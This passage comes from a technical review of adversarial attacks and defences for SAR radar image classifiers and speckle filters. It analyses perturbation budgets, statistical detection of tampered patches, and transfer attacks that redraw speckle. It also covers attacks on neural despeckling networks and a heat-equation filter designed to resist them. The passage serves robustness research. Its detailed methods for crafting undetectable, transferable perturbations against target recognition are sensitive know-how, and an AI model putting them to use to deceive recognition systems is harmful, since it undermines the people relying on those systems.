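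| Looks | Mean of log-speckle | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 dB | 5.6 dB |
| 4 | −0.6 dB | 2.3 dB |
| 16 | −0.1 dB | 1.1 dB |

A change in decibels is the same whether one measures amplitude or intensity, so these figures apply directly to an attack on amplitude images. On a 40 dB logarithmic scale, a budget of 8/255 corresponds to 1.3 dB, which is less than a quarter of the natural spread at one look but more than half of it at four looks.

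The natural spread also varies within a chip. A strong scattering centre varies by 7% in amplitude, a spread of only 0.6 dB. A change of 1.3 dB is twice the natural spread there, but a small fraction of it in grass. A ratio budget is therefore too loose on strong scatterers and too tight in grass, the reverse of an additive budget, though the mismatch is much smaller. Giving each pixel a budget proportional to its own natural spread would correct this, but it requires deciding which pixels are dominated by a single scatterer.

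The symmetry of the limit is another simplification. Single-look intensity falls 10 dB or more below the reflectivity in about one pixel in ten, but rises 10 dB or more above it in only one pixel in 22,000. Brightening a pixel is therefore more suspicious than darkening it by the same ratio. Log-speckle follows the Fisher–Tippett distribution, which is asymmetric. Fracastoro and colleagues report that filters designed for Gaussian noise do poorly on log-scaled SAR images unless they are adapted to this distribution. A perturbation budget that treats log-speckle as Gaussian would also ignore the asymmetry.

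### Published work that comes close

Outside radar, Yang and Ji (2019) used multiplicative adversarial perturbations to train networks in *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations*. On standard benchmarks, accuracy matched or beat the state of the art, and training was about 30% faster than with additive perturbations. They describe their perturbations as "much more perceptible and interpretable" than additive ones. So multiplying pixels did not make attacks on photographs harder to see, and the case for using ratios in radar depends on how radar images form.

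In SAR, researchers use multiplicative or log-domain changes mostly as random noise. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), which trains classifiers on simulated images for use on measured ones, treats log-scaled speckle as an additive term and adds Gaussian noise on top, partly to stop the network from learning the clutter. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), on general-purpose SAR networks, multiplies 64 test images by log-normal random factors, five times each, to see which image features stay stable. The factors have a spread of 5% to 25% in intensity (0.2 to 1.1 dB), equivalent to the speckle left after averaging about 400 looks at the low end and 16 at the high end. This is far below the 5.6 dB of a single-look image. Stability under random factors of this size is not evidence of robustness to chosen ones, as the comparison of Gaussian noise and FGSM at equal size already showed for additive changes.

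Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, use gamma speckle in adversarial training. They study federated learning, in which several sites train one network without sharing their images, and a malicious site may plant a hidden trigger that later causes errors. Their server makes training samples by multiplying an image by one plus a gamma-distributed random number and then adding the suspected trigger. They report higher accuracy and fewer successful triggers than existing defences on MSTAR and on OpenSARShip, a set of ship images. However, the speckle is drawn at random rather than chosen as the worst case. It also differs from real speckle because gamma-distributed numbers are positive, so the multiplier always exceeds one and can only brighten a pixel, whereas most speckle values in a single-look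 image are below one.

*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* comes closest to a ratio budget among actual attacks. It outlines the target with a brightness threshold, then uses an evolutionary search to choose the positions and amplitudes of a few scattering centres inside the outline. The amplitudes must stay within the radar's dynamic range, the ratio between the strongest and weakest signals it can record. The attack succeeded 35.81% of the time on average over ten classifiers, and its physical consistency was checked by simulating the radar echoes. However, the dynamic range does not limit how far a pixel may move from its original value, so it would allow a weak return to become as bright as the strongest one.

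Even studies that model speckle as multiplicative often use additive perturbation budgets. Ran and colleagues model speckle as a gamma-distributed factor and take logarithms inside their despeckling network, but they limit attacks on it with L2 and L∞ norms on the noisy image.

### Budgets on the distribution

A change can stay well within the natural range at every pixel and still be obvious over a patch. To measure this, let p be the law of the original intensities and q the law after the attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

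D(p‖q) = ∫ p(I) · ln(p(I)/q(I)) dI

This is the average, over intensities drawn from p, of the log of the ratio of each value's density under p to its density under q. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose an attacker raises the intensity of single-look clutter by a factor r. Then p is exponential with mean R, and q is exponential with mean rR. Inserting both gives ln(p/q) = ln r − I/R + I/(rR). The average of I under p is R, so

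D(p‖q) = ln r + 1/r − 1

For a uniform gain of 25%, r = 1.25 and the divergence is 0.223 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.023 nats per pixel. In the opposite direction, D(q‖p) is 0.027. The gain is just under 1 dB, about a sixth of the natural standard deviation, and is too small to detect in one pixel.

Log probabilities add across independent pixels, so 100 pixels give 2.3 nats. Since e^2.3 ≈ 10, a typical unaltered patch of that size provides evidence of about ten to one against the gain. The table below applies this to a defender who knows R and flags any patch whose average intensity exceeds a threshold, set so that 5% of genuine patches are flagged. For exponential intensities, no other test catches more altered patches at the same false-alarm rate.

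| Independent pixels | Total divergence | Altered patches detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 nats | 9% |
| 10 | 0.23 nats | 20% |
| 100 | 2.3 nats | 73% |
| 400 | 9.3 nats | 99.7% |

Changes that pass a statistical test at each pixel can therefore fail when the pixels are tested together. A distribution budget accounts for this by limiting the total divergence over the image rather than the change at each pixel. Averaging more looks reduces the changes it allows, because the divergence per pixel grows in proportion to the number of looks, L. At four looks, 25 independent pixels already give 2.3 nats. The budget allows larger changes when neighbouring pixels are correlated, because 100 adjacent pixels then contain fewer than 100 independent samples.

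Brightening half the pixels and darkening the other half still changes the speckle statistics detectably. If an attacker raises half the pixels in single-look clutter by 1.3 dB and lowers the rest by 1.3 dB, regardless of how bright they are, the mean intensity rises by only 4.5%, but the intensities spread out. The equivalent number of looks, a common measure of this spread defined as the squared mean divided by the variance, falls from 1 for pure single-look speckle to 0.86. Its sampling error over 5,000 independent pixels is about 0.03, so the deviation from the exponential law is clear.

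An equivalent number of looks below one may not be clear evidence of an attack, because real ground is not uniform. *Hypothesis Testing in Speckled Data with Stochastic Distances* (Nascimento, Cintra and Frery, 2012) fitted the G⁰ law, in which reflectivity varies from pixel to pixel, to radar data from the area around Munich. With the parameters it reports for three samples of pasture, an unattacked single-look image of the same grass would have an equivalent number of looks between 0.82 and 0.87. The balanced 1.3 dB attack on uniform ground produces a value in the same range. A defender therefore needs to know what genuine images of that kind of terrain look like. The more natural texture the reference law includes, the more an attacker can change the image without being detected.

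Outside radar, *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from ordinary data, since otherwise the classifier would get them right. A suitable test should then detect the difference, given enough examples. In SAR, a single chip contains thousands of speckle values, so the defender need not collect a set of suspect images. But the argument assumes that classifiers make no errors on data from the natural distribution. In practice they do, and an attacker can look for natural-looking images on which they fail.

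Su, Quan and colleagues, in *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR*, used a trained object detector to set the perturbation budget. They balanced the victim model's accuracy against LPIPS, a similarity score for photographs based on neural-network features, and then found the point at which the detector could identify the perturbation. With YOLOv10, this point was a perturbation factor of 0.031, where accuracy had fallen to 28.81%. With Faster R-CNN, it was 0.045, where accuracy was 12.37%. Tying the budget to what a defender can detect is sensible, but the result depends on the detector, and neither LPIPS nor an object detector tests whether the altered pixels follow the speckle law.

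### A distribution test has no memory of the original

Any fresh speckle pattern passes a test against the speckle law, however far it is from the original, because the test does not compare the altered image with the one the radar recorded. If n₁ and n₂ are independent single-look speckle values for the same pixel, the chance that n₂ exceeds k times n₁ is the average of exp(−k·n₁), which is 1/(1 + k), so the chance that the two differ by more than a factor k in either direction is 2/(1 + k). With a fresh pattern, half of all pixels would change by more than a factor of three in intensity, or 4.8 dB, and 85% would exceed a ratio budget of 1.3 dB.

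A test that uses only the histogram is weaker still, because an attacker could shuffle the pixels of a field so that the bright ones form the outline of a tank without changing the histogram. The exponential law does not rule this out either, because if pixels are independent and the field is uniform, every arrangement of the same values is equally probable.

An attacker can also use shuffling to attack the classifier directly, by ranking the clutter pixels by the gradient of the loss and giving the largest speckle values to the pixels with the largest gradients. For 5,000 pixels with Gaussian-distributed gradients, this would raise the loss by more than 60 times the standard deviation that random speckle causes, if the loss were roughly linear. The loss will not stay linear over changes this large, so the real gain would be different. But the calculation shows that preserving the speckle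 histogram exactly does little to constrain an attacker.

### Adversarial speckle

What a distribution test lacks is a connection to the scene, and the multiplicative model can supply it. Hold the reflectivity R of every pixel fixed, and let the attacker choose only the speckle:

maximise L(F(R × n′), y) over speckle patterns n′ in T

L is the loss, F is the classifier (including the conversion from intensity to its usual input), and T is a set of typical speckle patterns. One could call the solution adversarial speckle, meaning the worst pattern for the classifier among those the radar might plausibly have recorded over the same scene.

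The restriction to T is essential because the exponential law gives every positive pattern some probability. Without T, the attacker could set n′ to the image of another vehicle divided by R, and the result would be an image of that vehicle. In information theory, a sequence is typical if its average −ln p is close to the expected value. For speckle with the law exp(−n), −ln p equals n, so this definition only requires the speckle to average about one. A perfectly smooth pattern with n′ = 1 everywhere would qualify. A useful T must also constrain the histogram, the equivalent number of looks and the correlation between neighbouring pixels. For complex data, it must also require the pattern to fit within the radar's frequency band.

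Adversarial speckle preserves the label by keeping R fixed, whereas perturbations to photographs preserve it by being invisible. R describes how the ground and the vehicle reflect on average. The same scene would have produced different speckle if the blades of grass had stood a centimetre differently or the aircraft had flown a slightly different track. An image made from the same R and a typical n′ is one that the scene could have produced, so the label stays correct even if most pixels change visibly, and a classifier that changes its answer is wrong.

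Conversely, a change can be hard to see and still alter the scene. According to Nascimento and colleagues, reflectivity depends on physical properties such as moisture. A 25% gain over a whole field is nearly invisible in single-look speckle, but for a classifier that maps soil moisture, it may change the correct answer. Adversarial speckle rules out such a gain because it keeps the reflectivity R fixed, so the speckle would have to average 1.25 over the whole field, which is not typical.

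The simplest way to look for adversarial speckle is to draw K random patterns and keep the one with the highest loss. Some published attacks redraw speckle inside their search loop. If a classifier fails on 1% of random patterns, 300 draws find a failure with 95% probability. The chosen pattern remains hard to detect. If a test flags a genuine pattern with probability α, the chance that it flags any of the K candidates is at most Kα, so it flags the chosen one with at most that probability. With 300 draws, a test that raises one false alarm in 10,000 genuine images detects at most 3% of the attacks. By the same reasoning, the divergence between chosen and natural patterns over the entire image is at most ln K, or 5.7 nats for 300 draws, regardless of the number of pixels.

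A gradient search can go further, because the tests that define T constrain only a few statistics, while the clutter has thousands of free values. It is unknown how much damage such a search could do to a SAR classifier. The result would show whether the classifier's answer depends on an accident of the speckle, which a norm ball does not measure. An adversary on the ground could hardly arrange the grass to produce a chosen speckle pattern, so only someone who can edit the image file could use adversarial speckle as an attack. It could still be a useful reliability test, since speckle patterns arise by chance on every flight.

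The guarantee about the label depends on how accurately the attacker knows R, which a single image does not reveal. Averaging 25 independent single-look pixels still leaves an error of 20% and blurs any detail smaller than the patch. If a speckle filter smooths away part of the vehicle, the attack preserves the reflectivity of the blurred vehicle, not the real one. At scattering centres, the correct procedure is to hold the strong fixed return constant and redraw only the weak speckle around it, so the attacker can change the brightest parts of the target very little.

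Independent gamma speckle may also be a poor imitation of real speckle. *ScatSPADE* (2026), on turning optical images into radar-like ones, describes an attempt to improve realism by multiplying a generator network's output by such speckle at 3.33 looks. Instead, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rose from 22.6 to 239.3. *ScatSPADE* offers three explanations: real speckle varies with the scene, so the discriminator, the network trained to tell generated images from real ones, rejected the independent kind; the speckle made the gradients unstable; and it added random error to the loss. The generator's output also collapsed towards zero, so the experiment is better evidence about training with random speckle than about how easily a detector could recognise it in a well-made image.

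### What a defender can check without the clean image

A defender usually has only the received image, with no clean version for comparison. Research on speckle filters has the same problem and provides a suitable check. In *Unassisted Quantitative Evaluation Of Despeckling Filters*, Gomez, Ospina and Frery (2017) divide the observed intensity by the filtered image. If the filter recovered the reflectivity R perfectly, the ratio would be pure speckle, meaning independent gamma values with mean one and the right number of looks. They use two tests to check whether the ratio has these properties.

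One test of despeckling filters examines the ratio of the original image to the filtered one. In automatically selected areas without texture, it compares the mean of the ratio with one and the ratio's equivalent number of looks with that of the original image. To find leftover structure, it reduces the ratio image to eight grey levels, measures how similar neighbouring pixels are, and compares the result with the average after 100 random shuffles of all the pixels. Shuffling makes no difference to pure speckle, but it destroys any pattern and so changes the score. This test would expose bright pixels arranged into the outline of a tank if the filter left the outline in the ratio. *Guided patch-wise nonlocal SAR despeckling* (2018) uses a similar measure, based on how closely each pixel in the ratio image resembles its immediate neighbours.

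Gomez and colleagues assume the image is genuine and use it to judge the filter. A defender would have to rely on the filter to judge the image, and no filter is good enough for that without calibration. In their example from Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany, an acceptable filter left visible traces of buildings in the ratio of a genuine image. A genuine image with correlated speckle would also fail the shuffling test. The defender therefore has to run the same filter on many genuine images from the same radar to establish the usual range of scores, then look for scores outside it.

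The ratio test also misses the uniform 25% gain. A filter treats a brighter field as a field with higher reflectivity, so the gain ends up in the filtered image and the ratio remains perfect speckle. To find it, the defender must compare the field with its surroundings or with a calibrated reference. Nascimento and colleagues provide a test for whether two regions follow the same law. For regions of m and n pixels its statistic is

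S = 2mn/(m + n) · d

where d is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. For exponential clutter with one unknown mean, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The 25% gain has d = 0.025. If both regions contain 100 independent pixels and their averages come out exactly as expected, S is 2.5 and the gain passes. With 1,000 reference pixels S rises to 4.5, just enough to raise an alarm. Not knowing the clean reflectivity therefore makes detection considerably harder, and the comparison only works if the two regions had the same reflectivity to begin with.

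Passing such checks does not prove that an image is genuine. Mandelli and colleagues found that simulating a new radar acquisition of an edited scene can hide the edits from forensic detectors.

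## Attacks that redraw speckle and attacks on speckle filters

*Speckle-Variant Attack* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) and the method that Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM* both redraw an image's speckle to help an ordinary additive perturbation transfer from a surrogate to a network that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker uses the redrawn speckle only to search for this perturbation, not as adversarial speckle, and then adds the perturbation to the original image with its original speckle.

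### Overfitting to one speckle pattern

A gradient attack measures how the surrogate's loss responds to each pixel of one image. In a single-look image the speckle is as strong as the signal, so much of that response may come from the speckle. Wan and colleagues argue that speckle gives a network many features that are less robust than those of the target. A perturbation that exploits how the surrogate handles these features will have little effect on a network that handles them differently. This resembles overfitting in training, except that the attacker fits a perturbation instead of weights.

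The remedy also comes from training, where engineers vary the images at random so that a network cannot memorise them. Let T(x, n) be the image x after a filter has removed its speckle and the attacker has multiplied the result by new random speckle n. The attacker looks for one perturbation that works on average over n:

maximise the average over n of L(F(T(x + δ, n)), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here the speckle n is random and the attacker chooses δ, which can change the reflectivity too. In a search for adversarial speckle, the attacker would choose n and leave the reflectivity unchanged.

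The evidence that each network uses the clutter in its own way is mixed. If it were true, we would expect perturbations on the clutter to transfer worse than perturbations on the target. In Kim and colleagues' tests they transferred far better, although the clutter attack was also much larger. Perhaps the networks respond similarly to the general brightness and texture of the MSTAR fields, which remain when the speckle is redrawn, but differ in how they respond to individual speckle grains, which change. No experiment has tested these two effects separately.

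### The Lee filter

To replace the speckle, the attacker first has to remove the old pattern. Wan and colleagues use the Lee filter, which J. S. Lee published in 1980. For each pixel x, the filter takes the mean x̄ of a small surrounding window and returns

R̂ = x̄ + b(x − x̄), with b = 1 − Cₙ²/Cₓ²

Cₓ is the window's standard deviation divided by its mean. Cₙ is the same ratio for pure speckle, which is 1 for single-look intensity and 0.52 for single-look amplitude. To a first approximation, the variance in the window is the variance of the reflectivity plus the variance from speckle, and b is the reflectivity's share of the total. On uniform grass, Cₓ is close to Cₙ, so b is close to zero and the filter returns the local average. If the formula gives a negative b, the filter uses zero.

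The filter does very little near a strong scattering centre. In a 7 by 7 pixel window of single-look clutter where one pixel has a hundred times the average intensity of the rest, Cₓ² is about 22 and b is about 0.95. The bright pixel keeps nearly all of its brightness, as it should. But the same b applies to any neighbour whose window contains the bright pixel, so the speckle around it survives as well. On a vehicle covered in scattering centres, multiplying the filtered image by new speckle therefore mostly adds a second layer of speckle to the original one.

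The new factor also disturbs the target far more than natural speckle would. A scattering centre a hundred times as intense as the surrounding speckle normally varies by about 14% in intensity from one speckle pattern to another, but the new factor makes it vary by 100%, as grass does.

Peng and colleagues mention a related problem in the notes to their published code. A transformation helps only if it roughly preserves the surrogate's loss. If changing the speckle makes the surrogate misclassify the image, the gradient at the changed image is of little use for attacking the original. They warn that DenseNet121 overfits badly enough for this to happen, and that the speckle step and two general-purpose transformations may then all perform worse. The method is therefore least reliable on the surrogates that depend most on a particular speckle pattern, which are the ones where it should help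 most.

### The update loop

Wan and colleagues start from MI-FGSM, a version of FGSM that takes several small steps and follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. They use T = 10 iterations with a step size of α = ε/T.

1. The attacker moves the current image slightly further in the direction of earlier gradients, to see where the search is heading. An optimiser called AdaBelief sets the size of this look-ahead, which is larger when recent gradients agree.
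2. With probability 0.5, the attacker applies the Lee filter to the look-ahead image and multiplies it by fresh speckle. Otherwise the image stays as it is.
3. The surrogate classifies the result. If there are several surrogates, the attacker takes a weighted sum of their outputs before computing the loss.
4. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the look-ahead image, divides it by its L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values), and combines it with a running average of earlier gradients. The combination is called quasi-hyperbolic momentum.
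5. Each pixel of the current image moves by α in the direction of the sign of this combined gradient g̃, and the attacker clips the total change to ε:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(g̃))

The attacker then discards the speckle from step 2, and the next transformed iteration uses a new pattern.

Redrawing the speckle in this loop can also reduce the perturbation's dependence on it. At the published settings, the running average adds only a thousandth of each new gradient. Even after ten steps, it contributes about 2% as much as the current gradient, so nearly every move follows the current gradient alone. Each pixel therefore gets ten steps of size ε/10. If the sign of a pixel's gradient does not depend on the speckle, all ten steps agree and the pixel moves by the full ε. If the sign changes randomly with each new pattern, most of the steps cancel and the typical change is only 0.3ε. The final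 perturbation is therefore strongest where the surrogate's response does not depend on the speckle.

With a redrawing probability of 0.5, about half of the steps still use the original speckle and are consistent with one another, which keeps the perturbation effective against the surrogate. Wan and colleagues varied the probability from 0 to 1 and found that higher values reduced success against the surrogate but increased it against other networks. This is consistent with the attack depending less on the surrogate's response to one speckle pattern.

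The filter may also help by smoothing the gradient, independently of the fresh speckle. The gradient passes back through the filter, which on grass is a local average, so the gradient at each pixel becomes an average over its neighbourhood. This favours smooth patches over isolated dots. Peng and colleagues also need a differentiable filter for their code. Other attacks smooth deliberately, such as one Lemeire and colleagues describe, which applies a Gaussian kernel to extract low-frequency features and improve transfer. Running the loop with the filter but without the new speckle would show how much of the benefit comes from smoothing.

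### An additive budget after all

The speckle model affects the gradient, but the final clip is the same as in PGD. It limits the change at each pixel to ±ε, whatever the pixel's brightness, and does not check whether the result follows any speckle law. Both attacks also allow large perturbations. Wan and colleagues set ε to 0.06, and the example command in Peng and colleagues' code sets it to 48/255, or about 0.19. By comparison, PGD with ε at 0.005 made Brignac and colleagues' undefended classifier misclassify every MSTAR chip, though PGD had full access to that network.

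On a linear amplitude scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.06 lets the attacker triple a clutter pixel of 0.03, a rise of 9.5 dB. If the clutter is Rayleigh-distributed with a mean of 0.03, 96% of its pixels lie below 0.06, so the attacker could set almost any clutter pixel to zero. With a budget of 48/255, the attacker can nearly double or almost erase a weak part of the target with an amplitude of 0.2. Filtering and redrawing the speckle during the search does not prevent such changes.

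Wan and colleagues describe the perturbation as almost invisible, citing its structural similarity scores. Their attack averaged 0.9750, against 0.9638 for MI-FGSM and 0.9745 for the next best method. The differences are again too small to conclude much about concealment.

### Does the noise match the data?

Wan and colleagues define their model for single-look intensity, where speckle follows an exponential distribution. They truncate the distribution at a value a, which removes the rare, very bright grains. However, MSTAR classifiers usually take amplitude, which is the square root of intensity, so the correct speckle factor is √n, where n is the exponential number. This factor follows a Rayleigh distribution. Multiplying an amplitude by n instead doubles the spread in decibels, from 5.6 to 11.1 dB.

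The printed formula has a second problem. It gives the transformed image as

ST(x) = [x̄ + b(x − x̄)] · e⁻ᶻ/(1 − e⁻ᵃ)

The fraction is the probability density of the truncated exponential distribution at z. Speckle should be a random draw from that distribution, so the factor should be z itself. If the code follows the formula and draws z from the distribution, e⁻ᶻ is uniformly distributed between e⁻ᵃ and 1. For a large a, the factor is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, so it can only darken a pixel, and it halves the pixel's value on average.

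| Factor applied to an amplitude pixel | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh, correct for one look | 0.52 | 5.6 dB |
| Exponential sample | 1.00 | 11.1 dB |
| Printed formula, large a | 0.58 | 8.7 dB |

The printed formula happens to be closer to real amplitude speckle than a correct exponential sample would be, apart from the loss of brightness. Wan and colleagues trained their networks with random brightness changes, so the surrogates may tolerate that loss.

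Neither problem invalidates the success rates, because the victim model never receives the artificial speckle, and a random factor can improve transfer without being realistic. But both problems make the results weak evidence that the attack works because it models radar speckle correctly.

### Results against unseen networks

Wan and colleagues tested ten networks on MSTAR and compared their attack with six others, including four iterative methods in the FGSM family. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer. With AlexNet as the surrogate, their attack did best against A-ConvNet (a small network designed for radar targets), where it succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the best competitor. Against InceptionV3, the rates were 14.5% and 7.5%. Averaged over all nine victims, the rates were 36% and 25%.

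An attacker who doesn't know the victim network gains a good deal from training several surrogates instead of one. When Wan and colleagues attacked VGGNet16 with the other nine networks as surrogates, they succeeded 62.0% of the time, against 44.3% for the best competing method. The best single surrogate reached 50.0%. The nine-network attack took about two seconds per chip on a laptop, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

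They also tested the attack on FUSAR-Ship, a set of satellite images of ships, using four ship types and five networks. The attack usually outperformed its competitors there too, but with MobileViTv2 as the surrogate and VGGNet16 as the victim, it succeeded in 16.0% of cases and a competitor in 23.5%. The ship results are less precise because the test set has only 86 images and the networks classify about 70% of them correctly, so a single image changes the success rate by nearly two percentage points.

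### What the speckle step contributes

Wan and colleagues also changed the optimiser, so comparisons with other attacks do not isolate the effect of speckle. Their ablation adds the components one at a time, always with several surrogate models. The table gives the average success rate over all victim models.

| Version of the attack | MSTAR | FUSAR-Ship |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.4% | 45.7% |
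| With quasi-hyperbolic momentum | 65.8% | 59.3% |
| With momentum and look-ahead optimiser | 71.9% | 64.5% |
| With momentum, optimiser and speckle step | 77.2% | 74.0% |

On MSTAR, the speckle step adds 5.3 of the 22.8 points gained, so the new optimiser and momentum account for about three quarters of the improvement. The speckle step's contribution ranges from 1.7 points for MobileNet to 10.4 for VGGNet16 across the victim networks. On the ships, it adds 9.5 points on average, but more than half of that comes from AlexNet, where attack success rose from 43.9% to 70.0%.

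Switching to the running average of gradients raised success on MSTAR by 11 points. A momentum gain that large is puzzling, because the average has almost no influence on the direction of a step at the published settings. The gain may come from dropping MI-FGSM's much heavier momentum, or the code may differ from the description. The text and the pseudocode disagree about which weight applies to the current gradient and which to the running average, but the average has little influence in either version.

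Wan and colleagues added the speckle step last, when many attacks were already succeeding, so it could add more to plain MI-FGSM. They also did not run the ablation with a single surrogate, which leaves the 28-point advantage from AlexNet to A-ConvNet unexplained. Averaging over several networks already reduces the dependence on any one of them, so speckle may matter more when the attacker has only one surrogate.

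It is also unclear whether the random change has to be speckle. DI-FGSM, one of the competitors, applies random transformations designed for photographs and averaged 61.5% on MSTAR, seven points above MI-FGSM. A fair test would combine those transformations with the new optimiser and compare them with the speckle step.

Another attack, described by Lemeire and colleagues, masks pixels at random to suppress speckle, then pushes the surrogate model's internal features as far as possible from those of the original image. Su and colleagues combine several image transformations in one attack and report that recognition accuracy fell to 8.96% on average, an improvement of only 2.25% over other methods.

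### Attacking the filter itself

Speckle filters are a target in their own right. Many are now neural networks, trained on pairs of clean and speckled images, and they can fail under small changes much as classifiers do. A filter has no label to get wrong, so the attacker tries to make its output as bad as possible. Let f be the speckled image, u the clean one and W the filter. The attack looks for

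maximise the difference between W(f + δ) and u, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This requires a speckle-free version of the image. Researchers have one when they add artificial speckle to a photograph, but a real attacker would have to estimate it, for example from the filter's output on the unattacked image.

Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, developed this method and called it denoising-PGD. They found that it worked on all current types of denoising network while leaving the noise distribution almost unchanged. According to *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (2024), the attack added artefacts and textures to the outputs, and every adversarial image also worked on every other network tested. It transferred much better between denoisers than Wan and colleagues' attack did between classifiers.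 One possible reason is that all denoisers learn nearly the same task of distinguishing noise from structure.

*Exploring the Robustness of Deep Image Despeckling Models in an Adversarial Perspective* (2024) applied denoising-PGD to SAR despeckling networks and examined how different ways of extracting features affect the networks' performance, in order to guide training. Ran and colleagues then used the same attack to test a filter they had designed to resist it.

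Because the filter takes logarithms, their additive budget again has more effect in the dark parts of the image. Adding 5 grey levels raises the logarithm by 0.41 at a pixel of level 10, but by only 0.02 at level 200.

### A filter with built-in smoothing

Under attack, the networks that Ran and colleagues tested mostly produced rapid oscillations between neighbouring pixels, in backgrounds that should have been smooth as well as on objects. Their own filter tries to damp these before they build up. It alternates five small denoising networks with five steps of the heat equation, which describes how differences in temperature even out over time. Each step divides every spatial frequency in the image by

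1 + 2τ(2 − cos h − cos v)

where h and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies in radians per pixel, and τ is the length of the step. Large uniform areas have frequencies near zero and pass through almost unchanged. At τ = 0.1, the setting used in training, each step nearly halves the finest checkerboard pattern.

The smoothing has to happen inside the network. When Ran and colleagues instead put a heat step after an ordinary despeckling network, larger values of τ blurred the image without removing the oscillations. By that stage, the errors caused by the attack are mixed with real detail, and a simple blur cannot separate them.

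Ran and colleagues also prove that their filter cannot amplify a perturbation, meaning that two inputs a small distance apart give outputs no further apart. The proof assumes that none of the small denoising networks amplifies differences. Nothing in the training procedure they describe enforces this assumption, so the proof does not guarantee that the trained filter behaves this way.

### The measured loss of quality

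Ran and colleagues used standard photographs with artificial single-look speckle and measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a decibel measure based on mean squared error that is higher for better images. They computed all the perturbations on a ten-layer version of SAR-CNN, an early despeckling network, and applied them to five filters.

| Filter | PSNR without attack | PSNR under attack | Loss |
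|---|---|---|---|
| SAR-CNN | 24.67 dB | 23.73 dB | 0.94 dB |
| AGSDNet | 25.64 dB | 24.15 dB | 1.49 dB |
| SAR-RDCP | 23.36 dB | 22.31 dB | 1.05 dB |
| TB-SAR | 24.64 dB | 23.85 dB | 0.79 dB |
| Heat-equation filter | 25.78 dB | 24.19 dB | 1.59 dB |

A loss of 0.79 to 1.59 dB means the squared error grew by about 20% to 44%. The heat-equation filter still scored best of the five under attack, but by only 0.04 dB, and its score fell the most. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is small but argue that the main benefit is visible in the images, where the oscillations are weaker. Averaging the error over all pixels can obscure this difference.

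An ablation measures the effect of the heat steps more directly. On one attacked photograph, the filter scored 0.29 dB higher at τ = 0.12 than a version retrained without the steps. On the same photograph without an attack, it scored only 0.04 dB lower.

Every perturbation came from SAR-CNN, so the result shows resistance to a transferred attack but does not test an attacker who knows the heat-equation filter. Such an attacker could compute gradients through the heat steps, which are linear, and look for smoother perturbations that pass through them.

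Ran and colleagues also compared their design with adversarial training. They trained a 17-layer SAR-CNN on images attacked with denoising-PGD, which doubled the memory requirement and more than doubled the time for the first pass through the data. The trained network lost only 0.69 dB under denoising-PGD, less than half the loss of the heat-equation filter. Training on that attack gave poor protection against MI-FGSM, under which the network lost 2.69 dB, compared with 1.74 dB for the heat-equation filter.

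Older filters seem to be less vulnerable. Ran and colleagues, citing Ning and colleagues, note that these attacks have little effect on classical methods such as BM3D, which averages similar patches of an image. The Lee filter shows why this is plausible. For a fixed b, its output is a weighted average of the pixels in the window, with no negative weights, so changing each pixel by at most ε changes the output by at most ε. An attacker can also influence b by changing the variation in the window, but this gives far less control over the output than a network with hundreds of thousands of weights does. However, older filters are less accurate. A version of BM3D adapted to speckle scored 21.52 dB on the unattacked photographs, lower than all five networks scored even under attack.

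### Attacks as a stand-in for real disturbances

Ran and colleagues are concerned mainly with rain, snow and other departures from the ideal speckle model, rather than attackers. They treat an adversarial perturbation as the worst such departure and suggest that a filter that resists it will also do better on real data. *Adversarial attack priors based nondivergence diffusion equation* extends this idea by using knowledge of possible adversarial perturbations to guide a speckle filter.

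Their results give this only limited support. On three real SAR images, the heat-equation filter and TB-SAR removed speckle about equally well, although TB-SAR had lost half as much PSNR under attack. SAR-CNN had also lost less PSNR than the heat-equation filter, but it left white specks all over the real images, which had not been attacked. A filter can therefore withstand worst-case additive perturbations better than another and still do worse on unfamiliar radar images.

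### A classifier behind the filter

None of these experiments put a classifier after the attacked filter, so they do not show how a loss of 1 dB affects recognition. The attack raises the error of the filtered image without regard to any class boundary, so the resulting oscillations may or may not push the image across one.

The losses in the table are large enough to cause some concern. If the added error is unrelated to the existing error, they correspond to about 7 to 9 grey levels out of 255, or roughly 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brignac and colleagues' classifier became unreliable on MSTAR chips with random noise of 0.01, although the images and scales differ, and a classifier trained on filtered images might respond differently.

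An attacker with access to both the filter W and the classifier F can treat them as one function, F(W(x)), and use PGD to maximise its loss directly, without attacking the filter separately. The chain rule gives the gradient at each pixel by combining the filter's sensitivity with the classifier's. Wan and colleagues already compute such a gradient in half of their iterations, through a Lee filter followed by artificial speckle.

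For the same reason, a speckle filter is a doubtful defence against Wan and colleagues' attack. When an attacker optimises a perturbation through a filter, it keeps only the changes that still affect the surrogate after smoothing. A filter may well remove a perturbation made of isolated dots, which looks like grain. A different filter from the one used in the optimisation could weaken the attack, but Wan and colleagues did not test one in front of the victim model.

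A learned filter can also introduce errors. The white specks from SAR-CNN appeared on real radar images, and a classifier that identifies vehicles by their bright points could mistake such specks for scattering centres.

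## Warping and frequency-domain attacks

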